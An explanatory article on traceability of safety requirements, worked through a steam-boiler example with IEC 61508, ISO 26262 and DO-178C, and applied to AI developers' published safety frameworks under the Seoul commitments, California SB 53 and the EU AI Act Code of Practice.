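# Traceability of safety requirements in safety-critical engineering and in AI developers' safety commitments

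## What it means to trace a safety requirement

In safety engineering, traceability is the practice of recording how each safety goal leads to requirements, then to a design, and finally to tests and their results. Someone who wasn't involved in the work can then follow the chain in either direction and find where it breaks. Makers of aircraft software, railway signalling and medical devices keep such records because their safety standards require them. Since 2023, a number of companies that train highly capable AI models have published policies promising certain tests and safeguards, and some laws now require them to follow those policies. Checking whether a company kept such a promise is much like inspecting physical equipment, such as a boiler.

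### A boiler with a cut-off

Suppose a laundry has a small steam boiler whose steel vessel can take 10 bar of pressure. Two sensors measure the pressure and a controller reads them. If the reading climbs too high, the controller shuts the valve that feeds fuel to the burner. (A real boiler would also have a mechanical relief valve, which this one does without to keep the example small.)

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, here steam pressure beyond what the boiler can hold. The *safety goal* is the top-level statement of the harm that the makers must prevent, here that the boiler must not burst and hurt anyone. The makers cannot test this goal directly, so they break it into four safety requirements. A *safety requirement* states what a system or organisation must do to meet the goal, precisely enough for somebody to check. The makers also note each requirement's *trace links*,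 which are recorded relations between two items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it.

| Requirement | Link upward | Link downward |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Shut the fuel valve within 2 seconds of the pressure reaching 8 bar | Safety goal | Test: raise the pressure to 8 bar and time the valve |
| R2. Keep the valve shut until a person resets it by hand | Safety goal | None |
| R3. Shut the valve if the two sensors disagree by more than 0.5 bar | No parent; reason and safety review on file | Test: feed the controller two different readings |
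| R4. Ignore both sensors for the first 30 seconds after start-up | None | Test: raise the reading during start-up and confirm that the valve stays open |

A *forward trace* follows the links from the goal down to design, tests and results, to see whether anybody acted on the goal. It reaches a timed test through R1 but stops at R2, which is an *uncovered requirement*, meaning that no lower-level requirement, design item or test is linked to it. The hand reset may work well, but the makers have no record that it does.

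A *backward trace* goes from a test, design item or requirement up to the goal that justifies it. A backward trace from the last test in the table leads to R4 and stops there, because R4 is an *orphan requirement*, one with no parent goal or requirement to justify it. Perhaps somebody copied the rule from an older model whose sensors gave false alarms when cold. In this boiler, the rule disables the cut-off for half a minute at every start. Its test passes every time because it checks only that the controller ignores the sensors as R4 requires. A forward trace would not have found R4, because no link leads down to it from the goal.

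R3 has no parent either, but it is acceptable. It is a *derived requirement*, one that arises from a design decision and has no direct parent. The designers chose to fit two sensors, so they had to decide what happens when the two disagree. Engineers accept a derived requirement if somebody has recorded the reason for it and reviewed its effect on safety. Nobody did this for R4, and a review would probably have led to its removal.

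*Verification* is checking that the system meets its requirements, as when the technician raises the pressure to 8 bar and the valve shuts in 1.6 seconds. *Validation* is checking that meeting the requirements achieves the goal in use. If the hot brick lining of the furnace keeps boiling water after the fuel stops, and the pressure rises from 8 bar to 11, the boiler can pass its test of R1 and still burst. A complete set of links would not prevent this, but it would lead an investigator to the 8 bar figure and whatever reasoning was behind it. Each link is also only somebody's claim that two items belong together, so the entry in the table would look the same if the technician had run the test at 6 bar by mistake.

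### From a definition to the safety standards

A 1984 IEEE standard for software requirements documents already called for the origin of each requirement to be clear and for later documents to be able to refer back to it easily. Ten years later, in *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein defined requirements traceability as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards, and the field still quotes that definition. They wrote the paper because companies kept reporting trouble with traceability despite a growing number of standards and tools, and they blamed poor analysis of the problem.

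Gotel and Finkelstein's definition covers a requirement's whole life, including the stage before anybody wrote it into a specification. They treated that earlier stage, which covers who wanted the requirement and why, separately from the later one, in which the requirement becomes design, code and tests. R4 went wrong in the earlier stage, because the reason somebody had for the thirty seconds was lost.

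Safety standards use traceability because an outside assessor has to judge a system that other people built. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, has the objective that developers can show they met every requirement and that "no untraceable material has been introduced". Developers need forward traces for the first part and backward traces for the second.

The best-known general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical technology. It covers systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts that carry out safety functions, such as the boiler's cut-off. IEC describes it as a generic approach to all safety lifecycle activities. The standard grades safety functions by how reliable they must be, using four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). It is also a basis for other standards,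 and one of its major objectives, according to IEC (2010), is to help committees in particular industries write their own.

Many industries have their own standards based on IEC 61508. EE World's *What's the difference between IEC 61508 and 61511* lists IEC 61511 for the process industry, ISO 26262 for cars, EN 50128 for railways (since replaced by EN 50716), IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 62304 for medical devices. Omron's *What Application Sector Or Subsystem Standards Based On IEC 61508 Are There?* adds IEC 61513 for nuclear power plants. Aviation uses DO-178C, guidance for airborne software that is separate from the IEC family and has its own software levels, A to E. Both traditions require developers to verify the critical requirements and to use trace links to show that they did.

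### Safety frameworks for AI

A *safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Most frameworks are based on *capability thresholds*, which are described levels of model ability that trigger safeguards once reached. One common example is the ability to help a person with modest scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer checks whether a model has reached a threshold by running *evaluations*, which are tests of what the model can do, tends to do, or cannot do because something prevents it. *Safeguards* are measures that limit the harm a model could do or enable. They include security for the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy.

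METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one. All twelve policies describe measures to prevent misuse of a deployed model, nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which the company would halt development. Only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during evaluations, without which a low score may understate what the model can do.

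At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, turning a practice of a few companies into something like an industry norm. The commitments, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. If no mitigation could do that, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Near the end, the text includes a demand familiar from safety standards, that requirements be precise enough to check: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

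The UK government said the deadline was the AI summit in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined after Seoul, by METR's count. Six of the original sixteen (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) were not on METR's list of published policies ten months after that deadline. For those six, a forward trace from the Seoul promise to METR's list stops at the first link, as it does for R2.

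### When a published policy becomes a duty

Until 2026, nobody could fine a company just for ignoring its own framework. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, oversight of the most advanced AI rested largely on voluntary commitments. California changed that with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

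The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Because they must comply with the framework, breaking it is illegal and carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

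SB 53 also contains something close to a safety goal. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The law also requires a rudimentary trace. Whenever a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. It may include these summaries in the model's *system card*, the report that developers publish with a model to describe its evaluations and safeguards.

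How much this binds a company depends on what the company chose to write. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures. It also notes that lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' objections. The new maximum is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the rule, although penalties for multiple violations can add up. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes a complaint that is probably more serious. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. New York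 and Illinois have nevertheless followed California with their own laws based on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union took a less direct route. Its AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk", and a voluntary code gives those providers one way to show that they comply. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits signatories to creating a framework, implementing it and keeping it up to date. They must give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. At least once a year after a model reaches the market, they must also assess their own adherence and list every instance of non-adherence,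 with reasons. This assessment is closer to an engineer's gap analysis than anything in SB 53.

The Code has limited legal force. Following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and a signatory that neglects its framework risks a fine only if it thereby breaches the Act itself. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed. The Act also binds non-signatories, which have to prove compliance by other means.

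The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). That month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of which concerned safety, security and independent evaluation of models (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

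### A promise at the top, results at the bottom

Safety requirements for the laundry boiler and in the AI framework have the same structure. Each starts with a broad promise, that the vessel will not burst or that the model will not help anybody kill large numbers of people, and ends with test results. The results bear on the promise only through the steps that connect them. For an AI developer, those steps are thresholds, evaluations that can detect whether a model has crossed them, and safeguards that somebody has tried to defeat. Any of these can be missing even when the promise and the test results look sound. A company can describe a threshold and run no test for it, or report dozens of scores that relate to no threshold.

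A boiler maker keeps its trace for an assessor, who can ask for the rest of the file, whereas the public reader of an AI framework sees only what the company chose to put in the framework and the system card. SB 53 lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. So when outsiders cannot trace an AI commitment any further, they often cannot tell from public documents alone whether the company never did the work or did it and kept the record private.

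## Breaking a safety goal into testable requirements

IEC 61508 prescribes a sequence of steps for turning a safety goal, such as the laundry boiler's, into requirements that a technician can check with a pressure pump and a stopwatch. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so engineers can record trace links as they work.

### The sequence in IEC 61508

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
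|---|---|---|
| Hazard and risk analysis | The concept and scope of the equipment and its control system | Hazardous events, how each could come about, how likely it is and what harm it would do |
| Overall safety requirements | The hazardous events and their risks | Safety functions, each with the risk reduction it must deliver |
| Allocation | The safety functions and the protective systems available | An assignment of every function to one or more systems, and a SIL for each function that electronics carry out |
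| System safety requirements specification | The functions and SILs assigned to the electronic system | Settings, response times and behaviour when something fails |
| Software safety requirements specification | The system specification and the hardware design | What the software must do, and how rigorously to develop it |
| Tests | The requirements at every level and the finished parts | Results for software modules, then for the assembled software and hardware, then for the whole system |

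Every later step depends on the hazard and risk analysis. IEC (1997), a draft of the standard's first edition, requires analysts to consider all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, misuse and rare modes of operation. They must consider removing a hazard before guarding against it. They must also record their assumptions, such as how often the protection will be needed and how far they rely on people to step in. They must repeat the analysis if a later design decision changes its basis. In the draft's example, analysts expected a valve to fail either open or closed, but the detailed design revealed that it could also oscillate.

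The overall safety requirements don't specify a technology. For the boiler, one such requirement would be "stop heating the water before the pressure reaches 10 bar", which a fuel valve, a damper or an electric switch could achieve. Engineers choose the technology at allocation, and only then can they write R1, which specifies the fuel valve, 8 bar and 2 seconds.

The edition in force dates from 2010. The final vote on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists that edition as in development. The 61508 Association, a cross-industry group that promotes correct use of the standard, expects it to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new general part clarifies how far the standard covers AI software and sets levels of independence for the people who check the work. According to IEC's list of changes, the software part moves the traceability requirements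 from the individual phases into one table for the whole software life cycle. It also adds requirements on regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change.

### The boiler in numbers

Suppose the hazard analysis finds that the burner's ordinary pressure control sticks in the on position about once every ten years. In half of those failures, the laundry is drawing enough steam to keep the pressure down. In the rest, the pressure climbs and only the cut-off can stop it, so a dangerous demand on the cut-off arises 0.05 times a year. The makers could not have assumed a much lower failure rate, because IEC does not let them claim fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, or about one every eleven years, for an ordinary control system unless it is itself designed as a safety system.

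The makers also need to decide how often a burst would be tolerable. The standard does not decide this for them. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) notes that it neither specifies a SIL for any safety function nor mandates a way of determining one. Suppose they settle on 0.00001 bursts a year, or one in 100,000 years of running a boiler. Then:

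largest tolerable probability of failure on demand = 0.00001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.0002

The cut-off may fail on at most one demand in 5,000. The standard has two scales for converting such a figure into a SIL, one for functions needed no more than about once a year and one for functions in frequent or constant use.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (rare use) | Risk reduction (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or constant use) |
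|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

The boiler's target of 0.0002 failures per demand falls in SIL 3. Each SIL covers a tenfold range, so a cut-off that failed on 0.0009 of demands would also count as SIL 3, even though it would fail more than four times as often as the target allows. The trace should therefore record the numerical target as well as the SIL.

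The grade also depends on what the analysts assume. The boiler's makers assumed in effect that every burst would kill somebody. An exercise from a safety handbook, worked in O'Reilly's *Answers to Examples*, uses the same figures, 0.05 and 0.00001, but assumes a one in ten chance that the accident kills somebody. That raises the tolerable failure probability to 0.002, which is SIL 2.

Allocation can change the grade too. If the boiler had a mechanical relief valve that stuck on one demand in a hundred, the electronic cut-off could fail on two in a hundred, which is only SIL 1. An alarm that tells an attendant to turn off the fuel would help less. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator fails to act correctly one time in ten, and one in a hundred at best. Multiplying such figures is valid only if the protections are independent. IEC requires independent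 protections to work in different ways, use different kinds of equipment, share no part or power supply whose failure could disable them all, and have separate maintenance and test procedures. Makers who cannot meet these conditions must show by analysis that the protections are independent enough.

### Dividing the failure budget

This boiler has no relief valve, so its cut-off has to meet the full 0.0002. The cut-off fails if the sensors, the controller or the fuel valves fail. Because these failure probabilities are so small, the makers can add them, which lets them divide the 0.0002 among the three parts. They also divide the 2 seconds in R1.

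| Part | Share of the 0.0002 | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pressure sensors | 0.00006 | Report the pressure to within 0.2 bar and at most 0.3 seconds late | Apply a known pressure with a calibrated pump and record both outputs |
| Controller | 0.00002 | Cut the power to the fuel valves within 0.2 seconds of either reading reaching 7.8 bar | Feed in a false reading of 7.8 bar and time the output |
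| Two fuel valves in series | 0.00012 | Close fully within 1.5 seconds of losing power | Cut the power and time each valve |

The controller acts at 7.8 bar because a sensor may read 0.2 bar low. With the same tolerance, two healthy sensors can differ by up to 0.4 bar, so R3 allows a difference of up to 0.5 bar before the fuel is shut off.

The boiler originally had one fuel valve, and the arithmetic is what forces a second. A safety valve can sit broken for months without anybody noticing, so technicians run *proof tests*, periodic tests that look for hidden faults. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the usual approximation for a single component:

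average probability of failure on demand = λ × T ÷ 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between proof tests. The formula divides by two because a fault that starts at a random moment goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) assumes 2.1 undetected dangerous failures per million hours for a shut-off valve with its actuator and solenoid. With one test a year, a single valve would fail on about 0.009 of demands, more than seventy times the valves' share of the budget.

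A second valve helps less than it would if the two valves failed independently. The Association's example assumes that 10% of failures hit both valves together, as dirty fuel might, and these shared failures cause most of the pair's remaining risk. A pair tested once a year still fails on about 0.001 of demands. By the Association's formulas, the boiler's pair would fail on about 0.00011 of demands if a technician tests it every month. The sensors add just under 0.00006 if tested every three months, and a duplicated controller like the one in the Association's example adds about 0.000002. The total is roughly 0.00017, which is within the limit, but the laundry must keep testing the valves every month for as long as it owns the boiler.

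This total covers only random hardware failures. It excludes *systematic* failures, such as those caused by a programmer's mistake, because their probability cannot in general be quantified, as IEC acknowledges. For these, the standard instead prescribes development methods that get stricter as the SIL rises, and lets makers treat the target as met if they have satisfied all the standard's requirements. For software, the SIL therefore indicates how carefully people worked, and is linked to a failure rate only by convention.

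### Layers in cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the standard for cars, defines more of the layers between goal and parts. For a van with a powered sliding door, analysts rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how often the van is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could avoid the harm. The ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The safety goal might be that the door must not open while the van is travelling above 15 km/h. A *functional safety concept* then specifies what the van must do without fixing the technology. In this case, the van must check its speed and not open the door if the speed is too high. The *technical safety concept* turns this into a design. For example, the door controller might receive a speed message every 20 milliseconds and treat three missing messages in a row as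 a sign that the van is moving. Engineers derive the hardware and software requirements from this design.

ISO 26262 also lets designers split an integrity level between two independent elements. If the door goal has ASIL C, they could develop the door controller to level B and add a separate switch, developed to level A, that cuts power to the door motor above 15 km/h. Each element must be able to meet the goal alone, and no single fault may disable both. Designers can split level D into two Bs, or into a C and an A. The boiler's makers divided a failure probability, whereas the ISO rule divides the rigour of development and leaves the target for random hardware failures undivided.

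DO-178C starts lower because it covers only an aircraft's software. Under separate guidance, engineers assess how bad a failure would be for the aircraft, then give the software team system requirements and a software level. The team writes *high-level requirements* and then *low-level requirements*, which a programmer can turn into code without further information. At the stricter levels, the team keeps trace links in both directions between each layer and the next, down to the source code, and from requirements to tests and their results. It must also send derived requirements back to the people who assess the aircraft's safety. In the boiler example, R3 had this review and R4 did not. The software level sets how many objectives the team must meet, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A, but does not specify a failure probability.

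### Why a trace link is not a proof

Suppose the laundry replaces its fuel valves with cheaper ones that take 2.5 seconds to close, and somebody edits the valve requirement to match. The new valves pass their test, and all the trace links are still in place, from the valve test up to R1 and from R1 to the goal. But the cut-off now takes up to 3 seconds, and R1 allows only 2. So besides recording the links, somebody has to argue that the lower items are enough to achieve the upper one.

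Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, set out in 1997 what such an argument must contain. They called their paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, and Zave has since summed up its message as being that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". They use the word "requirement" for a condition in the world outside the machine, which for the boiler means the pressure in the vessel. A "specification" covers only what the machine itself does. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that it should tell an implementer enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. In their terms, R1, R2 and R3 are specifications. Zave and Jackson's condition is:

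K, S ⊢ R

The domain assumptions K and the specification S must together entail the requirement R. In other words, R must be true in every situation in which K and S are true. K and S must also be consistent with each other, because anything at all follows from a contradiction. For the boiler:

- R: the pressure never exceeds 10 bar.
- S: the fuel stops within 2 seconds of the pressure reaching 8 bar and stays off until a person resets it.
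- K: the pressure rises by at most 0.1 bar a second at full fire, and stored heat adds at most 1 bar after the fuel stops.

The highest possible pressure is then 8 + (2 × 0.1) + 1 = 9.2 bar, and R follows. Suppose that K is wrong because the furnace's hot brick lining adds 2.8 bar. The pressure then peaks at 11 bar, although the reasoning from K and S to R is still valid and every test of S still passes. The makers could bring the peak down to 9 bar by lowering the cut-off point to 6 bar. If they recorded the assumption about stored heat as an item with its own trace links, they can easily find everything that depends on the old figure, including the controller's setting and two of the tests. Many trace tables have no column for assumptions, only for requirements and tests.

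The failure budget also assumes that a proof test finds every fault. The 61508 Association compared a typical valve test with a list of the ways in which valves fail. Moving the valve, timing it and inspecting it covers 85% of failures. The other 15% are internal leaks, where the valve appears to close but still lets fuel through. In the Association's example, allowing for imperfect tests raises the total failure probability from 0.0014 to 0.0034. The effect is far larger for the boiler because its budget relies on frequent testing. If the monthly test finds 85% of valve faults and the rest are found only at an overhaul every ten years, the same formulas give the valves a failure probability of about 0.0017 instead of 0.00011. The cut-off drops to SIL 2 and the expected frequency of bursts is about nine times the tolerable one, even though the valves may have passed every monthly test. The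 makers also need a requirement that limits how much fuel a closed valve may leak, and a test for it.

Assumptions can also fail because of seemingly unrelated equipment. The computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde discusses an automatic handbrake in *From Worlds to Machines*. The brake should release when the driver wants to pull away, and the software infers this from a rise in engine speed. But engine speed also rises when someone turns on the air conditioning, so a controller that followed its specification perfectly could then release the brake of a parked car.

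### Conditions for a sound breakdown

A real system has many layers, and each needs an argument. Van Lamsweerde's method, KAOS (short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), represents these layers as a graph of goals and subgoals. Analysts ask "how?" to move down the graph and "why?" to move up. According to van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, they stop when a single agent can take responsibility for each subgoal. In KAOS, the subgoal is a *requirement* if that agent is the software being built, and an *expectation*, which the software cannot enforce, if the agent is a person or device in the environment. For example, the monthly valve test is an expectation on the laundry's technician.

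Robert Darimont and van Lamsweerde gave the formal conditions for a breakdown in 1996. Subgoals G1 to Gn refine a goal G, given the known facts about the domain, if they meet these conditions:

- *Completeness*: the subgoals and the domain facts together entail G.
- *Minimality*: without any one of the subgoals, they no longer entail G.
- *Consistency*: the subgoals and the domain facts do not contradict one another.

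The boiler's three response times meet all of these criteria. They add up to exactly the 2 seconds in R1, R1 fails if any one is removed, and a single machine can satisfy all three. Switching to the cheaper valves made the set incomplete.

Minimality can make a backup seem superfluous. If closing either of two fuel valves stops the fuel, the parent goal "the fuel stops" strictly needs a requirement on only one of them, even though the makers fitted the second because valves fail. Stating the parent goal in full, as "the fuel stops even if one valve sticks", makes both requirements necessary. If the parent goal does not mention failure, somebody trying to save money may remove the backup.

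R4, which makes the controller ignore its sensors for 30 seconds after start-up, is not used in any argument for the safety goal, so in van Lamsweerde's terms it is not *pertinent*. It can also conflict with R1, but only if somebody restarts a boiler that is still hot. A simple consistency check might miss this because the two rules are compatible as long as the pressure stays below 8 bar during start-up. Analysts using KAOS deliberately search for circumstances like this hot restart. For each goal, they assume it has failed and work backwards to *obstacles*, conditions that would defeat the goal and could really occur.

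Requirements written in ordinary language often fail these checks. Ladkin and Sieker (2014), in *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, describe an aircraft flight guidance system whose engineers expected their requirements to be complete, unambiguous and consistent. When researchers translated the requirements into formal logic and checked them against a model of the system, virtually every one needed changing. Even requirements that pass every check can fail to cover a hazard that the hazard analysis missed, because completeness is always relative to the goals and domain facts that somebody has identified.

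### Whether safety can be divided up

Some safety researchers think there is a more basic problem than missed hazards. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is an *emergent* property, which arises from how parts interact, so engineers can't establish it by examining the parts one at a time. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The probable cause was a brief false signal that the lander's legs normally produced as they unfolded. The software, as designed, treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. According to Leveson, the legs and the software both met their requirements.

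The boiler could fail in a similar way. Suppose its two sensors' readings drift apart on cold mornings, so that R3 triggers a fuel cut-off most days. To get the washing done, an attendant wedges the reset button down. The sensors, controller and valves all still meet their requirements, but the fuel no longer stays off after a cut-off.

Jennifer Black and Philip Koopman made the objection more precise in *System Safety as an Emergent Property in Composite Systems* (2009). They defined mathematically when subsystem goals add up to the goal of the whole system, and identified cases in which a safety goal can be partly decomposed. They then derived subsystem goals for a partly automated car and monitored goals at both levels while the car ran. The subsystem monitors caught some violations of the system's safety goals and missed others. This conclusion is milder than Leveson's because partial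 decomposition is still useful, but it means that passing every subsystem test does not guarantee that the whole system meets its safety goals.

Working from the top down has also drawn older criticism. After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised NASA for designing the Space Shuttle's main engine as a whole before it understood the materials and components. Software researchers have likewise argued that design decisions inevitably change the requirements that supposedly came first. Ladkin and Sieker accept much of this but defend the IEC sequence for safety requirements. They argue that harm happens in the physical world, so analysts can describe it without mentioning software; a boiler, for example, bursts at the same pressure whatever language its controller is written in. Analysts can therefore settle what must not happen before anybody designs the software,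 provided that their list of hazards is complete. Ladkin and Sieker concede that this is a large proviso, and cite an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose requirements researchers had formally checked for completeness and consistency, but which still turned out to have properties that can contribute to a collision.

Another reply is that engineers can write down an interaction as a requirement once they have noticed it. The boiler's makers could require the controller to ignore a reset button held down for more than five seconds, and link that rule to R2. Engineers who use STPA, Leveson's own method of hazard analysis, do much the same. They look for unsafe interactions between controllers, people and equipment, turn them into constraints, and trace each constraint to the hazard behind it. So Leveson objects mainly to how engineers find their requirements, and much less to recording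 where the requirements came from.

The objection is strongest against treating a full set of passed component tests as proof of safety. IEC 61508 doesn't allow that, since its sequence ends with validation of the whole system. For the boiler, validation could mean closing the steam outlet, jamming the burner control on and checking whether the pressure stays below 10 bar, with a temporary relief valve fitted in case it doesn't. This test would expose the brick lining, but it would expose the wedged reset button only if the attendant took part.

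## Finding orphan requirements and missing links

An engineer can check four requirements by eye, but a railway signalling system may have thousands, so engineers store the links as data and run a program that looks for gaps. Even a very simple program can find every missing link between items on its list, but it can't check whether a link is right.

### The trace matrix

A *trace matrix* is a table with one set of items down the side, another across the top, and a mark wherever someone has recorded a link between two items. The one below is for the boiler, which now has six requirements. R5 is the controller's part of R1, and R6 limits how much fuel may leak through a closed valve. G1 is the safety goal. D1 is the note that gives the reason for R3 and records its safety review. The makers have four tests on file (T1, T3, T4 and T5), and the boiler passed them all.

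| Requirement | Parent or reason | T1 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Shut the fuel valves within 2 seconds of the pressure reaching 8 bar | G1 | × | | | | |
| R2. Keep the valves shut until a person resets them by hand | G1 | | | | | |
| R3. Shut the valves if the two sensors disagree | D1 | | × | | | |
| R4. Ignore both sensors for 30 seconds after start-up | | | | × | | |
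| R5. Cut the power to the valves within 0.2 seconds of a 7.8 bar reading | R1 | | | | × | |
| R6. Let no more than a set amount of fuel through a closed valve | G1 | | | | | × |

R2 has no test and R4 has no parent. The matrix lists T6 as the test for R6, but T6 isn't on file. Perhaps a technician renumbered the test and forgot to update the matrix. Engineers call a link to an item that does not exist a *dangling reference*.

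A real project needs several such matrices. NASA's rule on tracing software requirements, *SWE-052*, requires managers to link six pairs of items for software in classes A to C. They must link software requirements to higher-level requirements, hazards, design components, tests and recorded non-conformances, and link design components to code. For class D, they need only link software requirements to hazards, tests and non-conformances. A requirement may need several tests, some of which may also cover other requirements.

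### The same links as a graph

A matrix shows one step at a time. To follow a whole chain, a program treats the items as points and the links as arrows from higher items to lower ones, which makes a *directed graph*. With H1 as the hazard of excessive pressure, the boiler's graph is:

```
H1 → G1
G1 → R1, R2, R6
R1 → R5, T1
R5 → T5
R6 → T6   (no such item)
D1 → R3
R3 → T3
R4 → T4
```

A system's makers need to store each link only once, because a program can follow it in either direction. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019), which draws on workshops with practitioners, describes it as a common misunderstanding that two-way tracing requires a separate link in each direction.

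Three checks find the gaps:

1. Look up both ends of every link in the list of items. Report any link with a missing end, and ignore it in the other checks.
2. From each goal and each requirement, follow the arrows down. Report the item if no path leads to a passed test.
3. From each requirement and each test, follow the arrows up. Report the item if no path leads to a hazard or to a recorded and reviewed reason.

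The first check reports the link from R6 to T6. The second reports R2 and R6. It doesn't report G1, because a path through R1 reaches a passed test, so the program has to check each requirement as well as each goal. The third check reports R4 and its test, T4.

The third check looks for a path all the way to a hazard or a reason, because a requirement can have a parent and still have no connection to safety. This would happen if two requirements were linked only to each other, each listed as the other's parent.

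The results give a coverage ratio for each direction:

forward coverage = requirements with a path to a passed test ÷ all requirements = 4 ÷ 6 = 67%

backward coverage = requirements and tests with a path to a hazard or reviewed reason ÷ all requirements and tests = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

A program that skipped the first check and counted every requirement with a mark under some test would wrongly include R6 and report forward coverage of 83%. R4 also raises the forward figure because it has a passed test, even though it disables the cut-off at every start. If the makers deleted R4 and T4, the boiler would be safer and backward coverage would rise to 100%, but forward coverage would fall to 3 out of 5, or 60%. It is better to leave orphans out of the forward ratio from the start.

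R2 and R6 are easy to fix. R2 needs a test, and R6 needs somebody to find T6 or write it again. R4 needs a decision, and NASA tells the project team and its assurance staff to discuss whether an orphan is necessary and, if it is, to add the missing source. But anyone could stop the program from flagging R4 by drawing an arrow from G1 to R4, which would bring backward coverage to 100% without making the boiler any safer.

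### Traces in IEC 61508

Part 7 of IEC 61508, a catalogue of techniques, lists the points at which forward and backward tracing are valuable. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024) reproduce both lists. The slides date the standard's last revision to 2002, but IEC published the second edition in 2010. A manager interviewed for *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (2017), a study of 14 people who work on safety-critical software, said the second edition introduced two-way traces. He said this made traces more useful, but they also cost more to maintain.

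Combined into one table, the two lists cover these pairs:

| Higher item | Lower item | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety needs | Safety requirements | | × |
| System safety requirements | Software safety requirements | × | |
| Software safety requirements | Software architecture | × | × |
| Software safety requirements | Software design | × | |
| Software architecture | Detailed design | | × |
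| Detailed design | Code | | × |
| Software design | Module and integration test specifications | × | |
| Design requirements for combining hardware and software | Integration test specifications | × | |
| Software safety requirements | Validation plan | × | × |
| Software safety requirements | Modification plan | × | × |
| Software design | Verification plan | × | × |
| The standard's rules on safety assessment | Assessment plan | × | |

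The lists include a backward trace from code to detailed design, which would expose code that nobody designed, but no forward trace from detailed design to code. They also stop at plans and test specifications. For the second check, which confirms that the boiler passed its tests, the makers also need links from the test specifications to the results.

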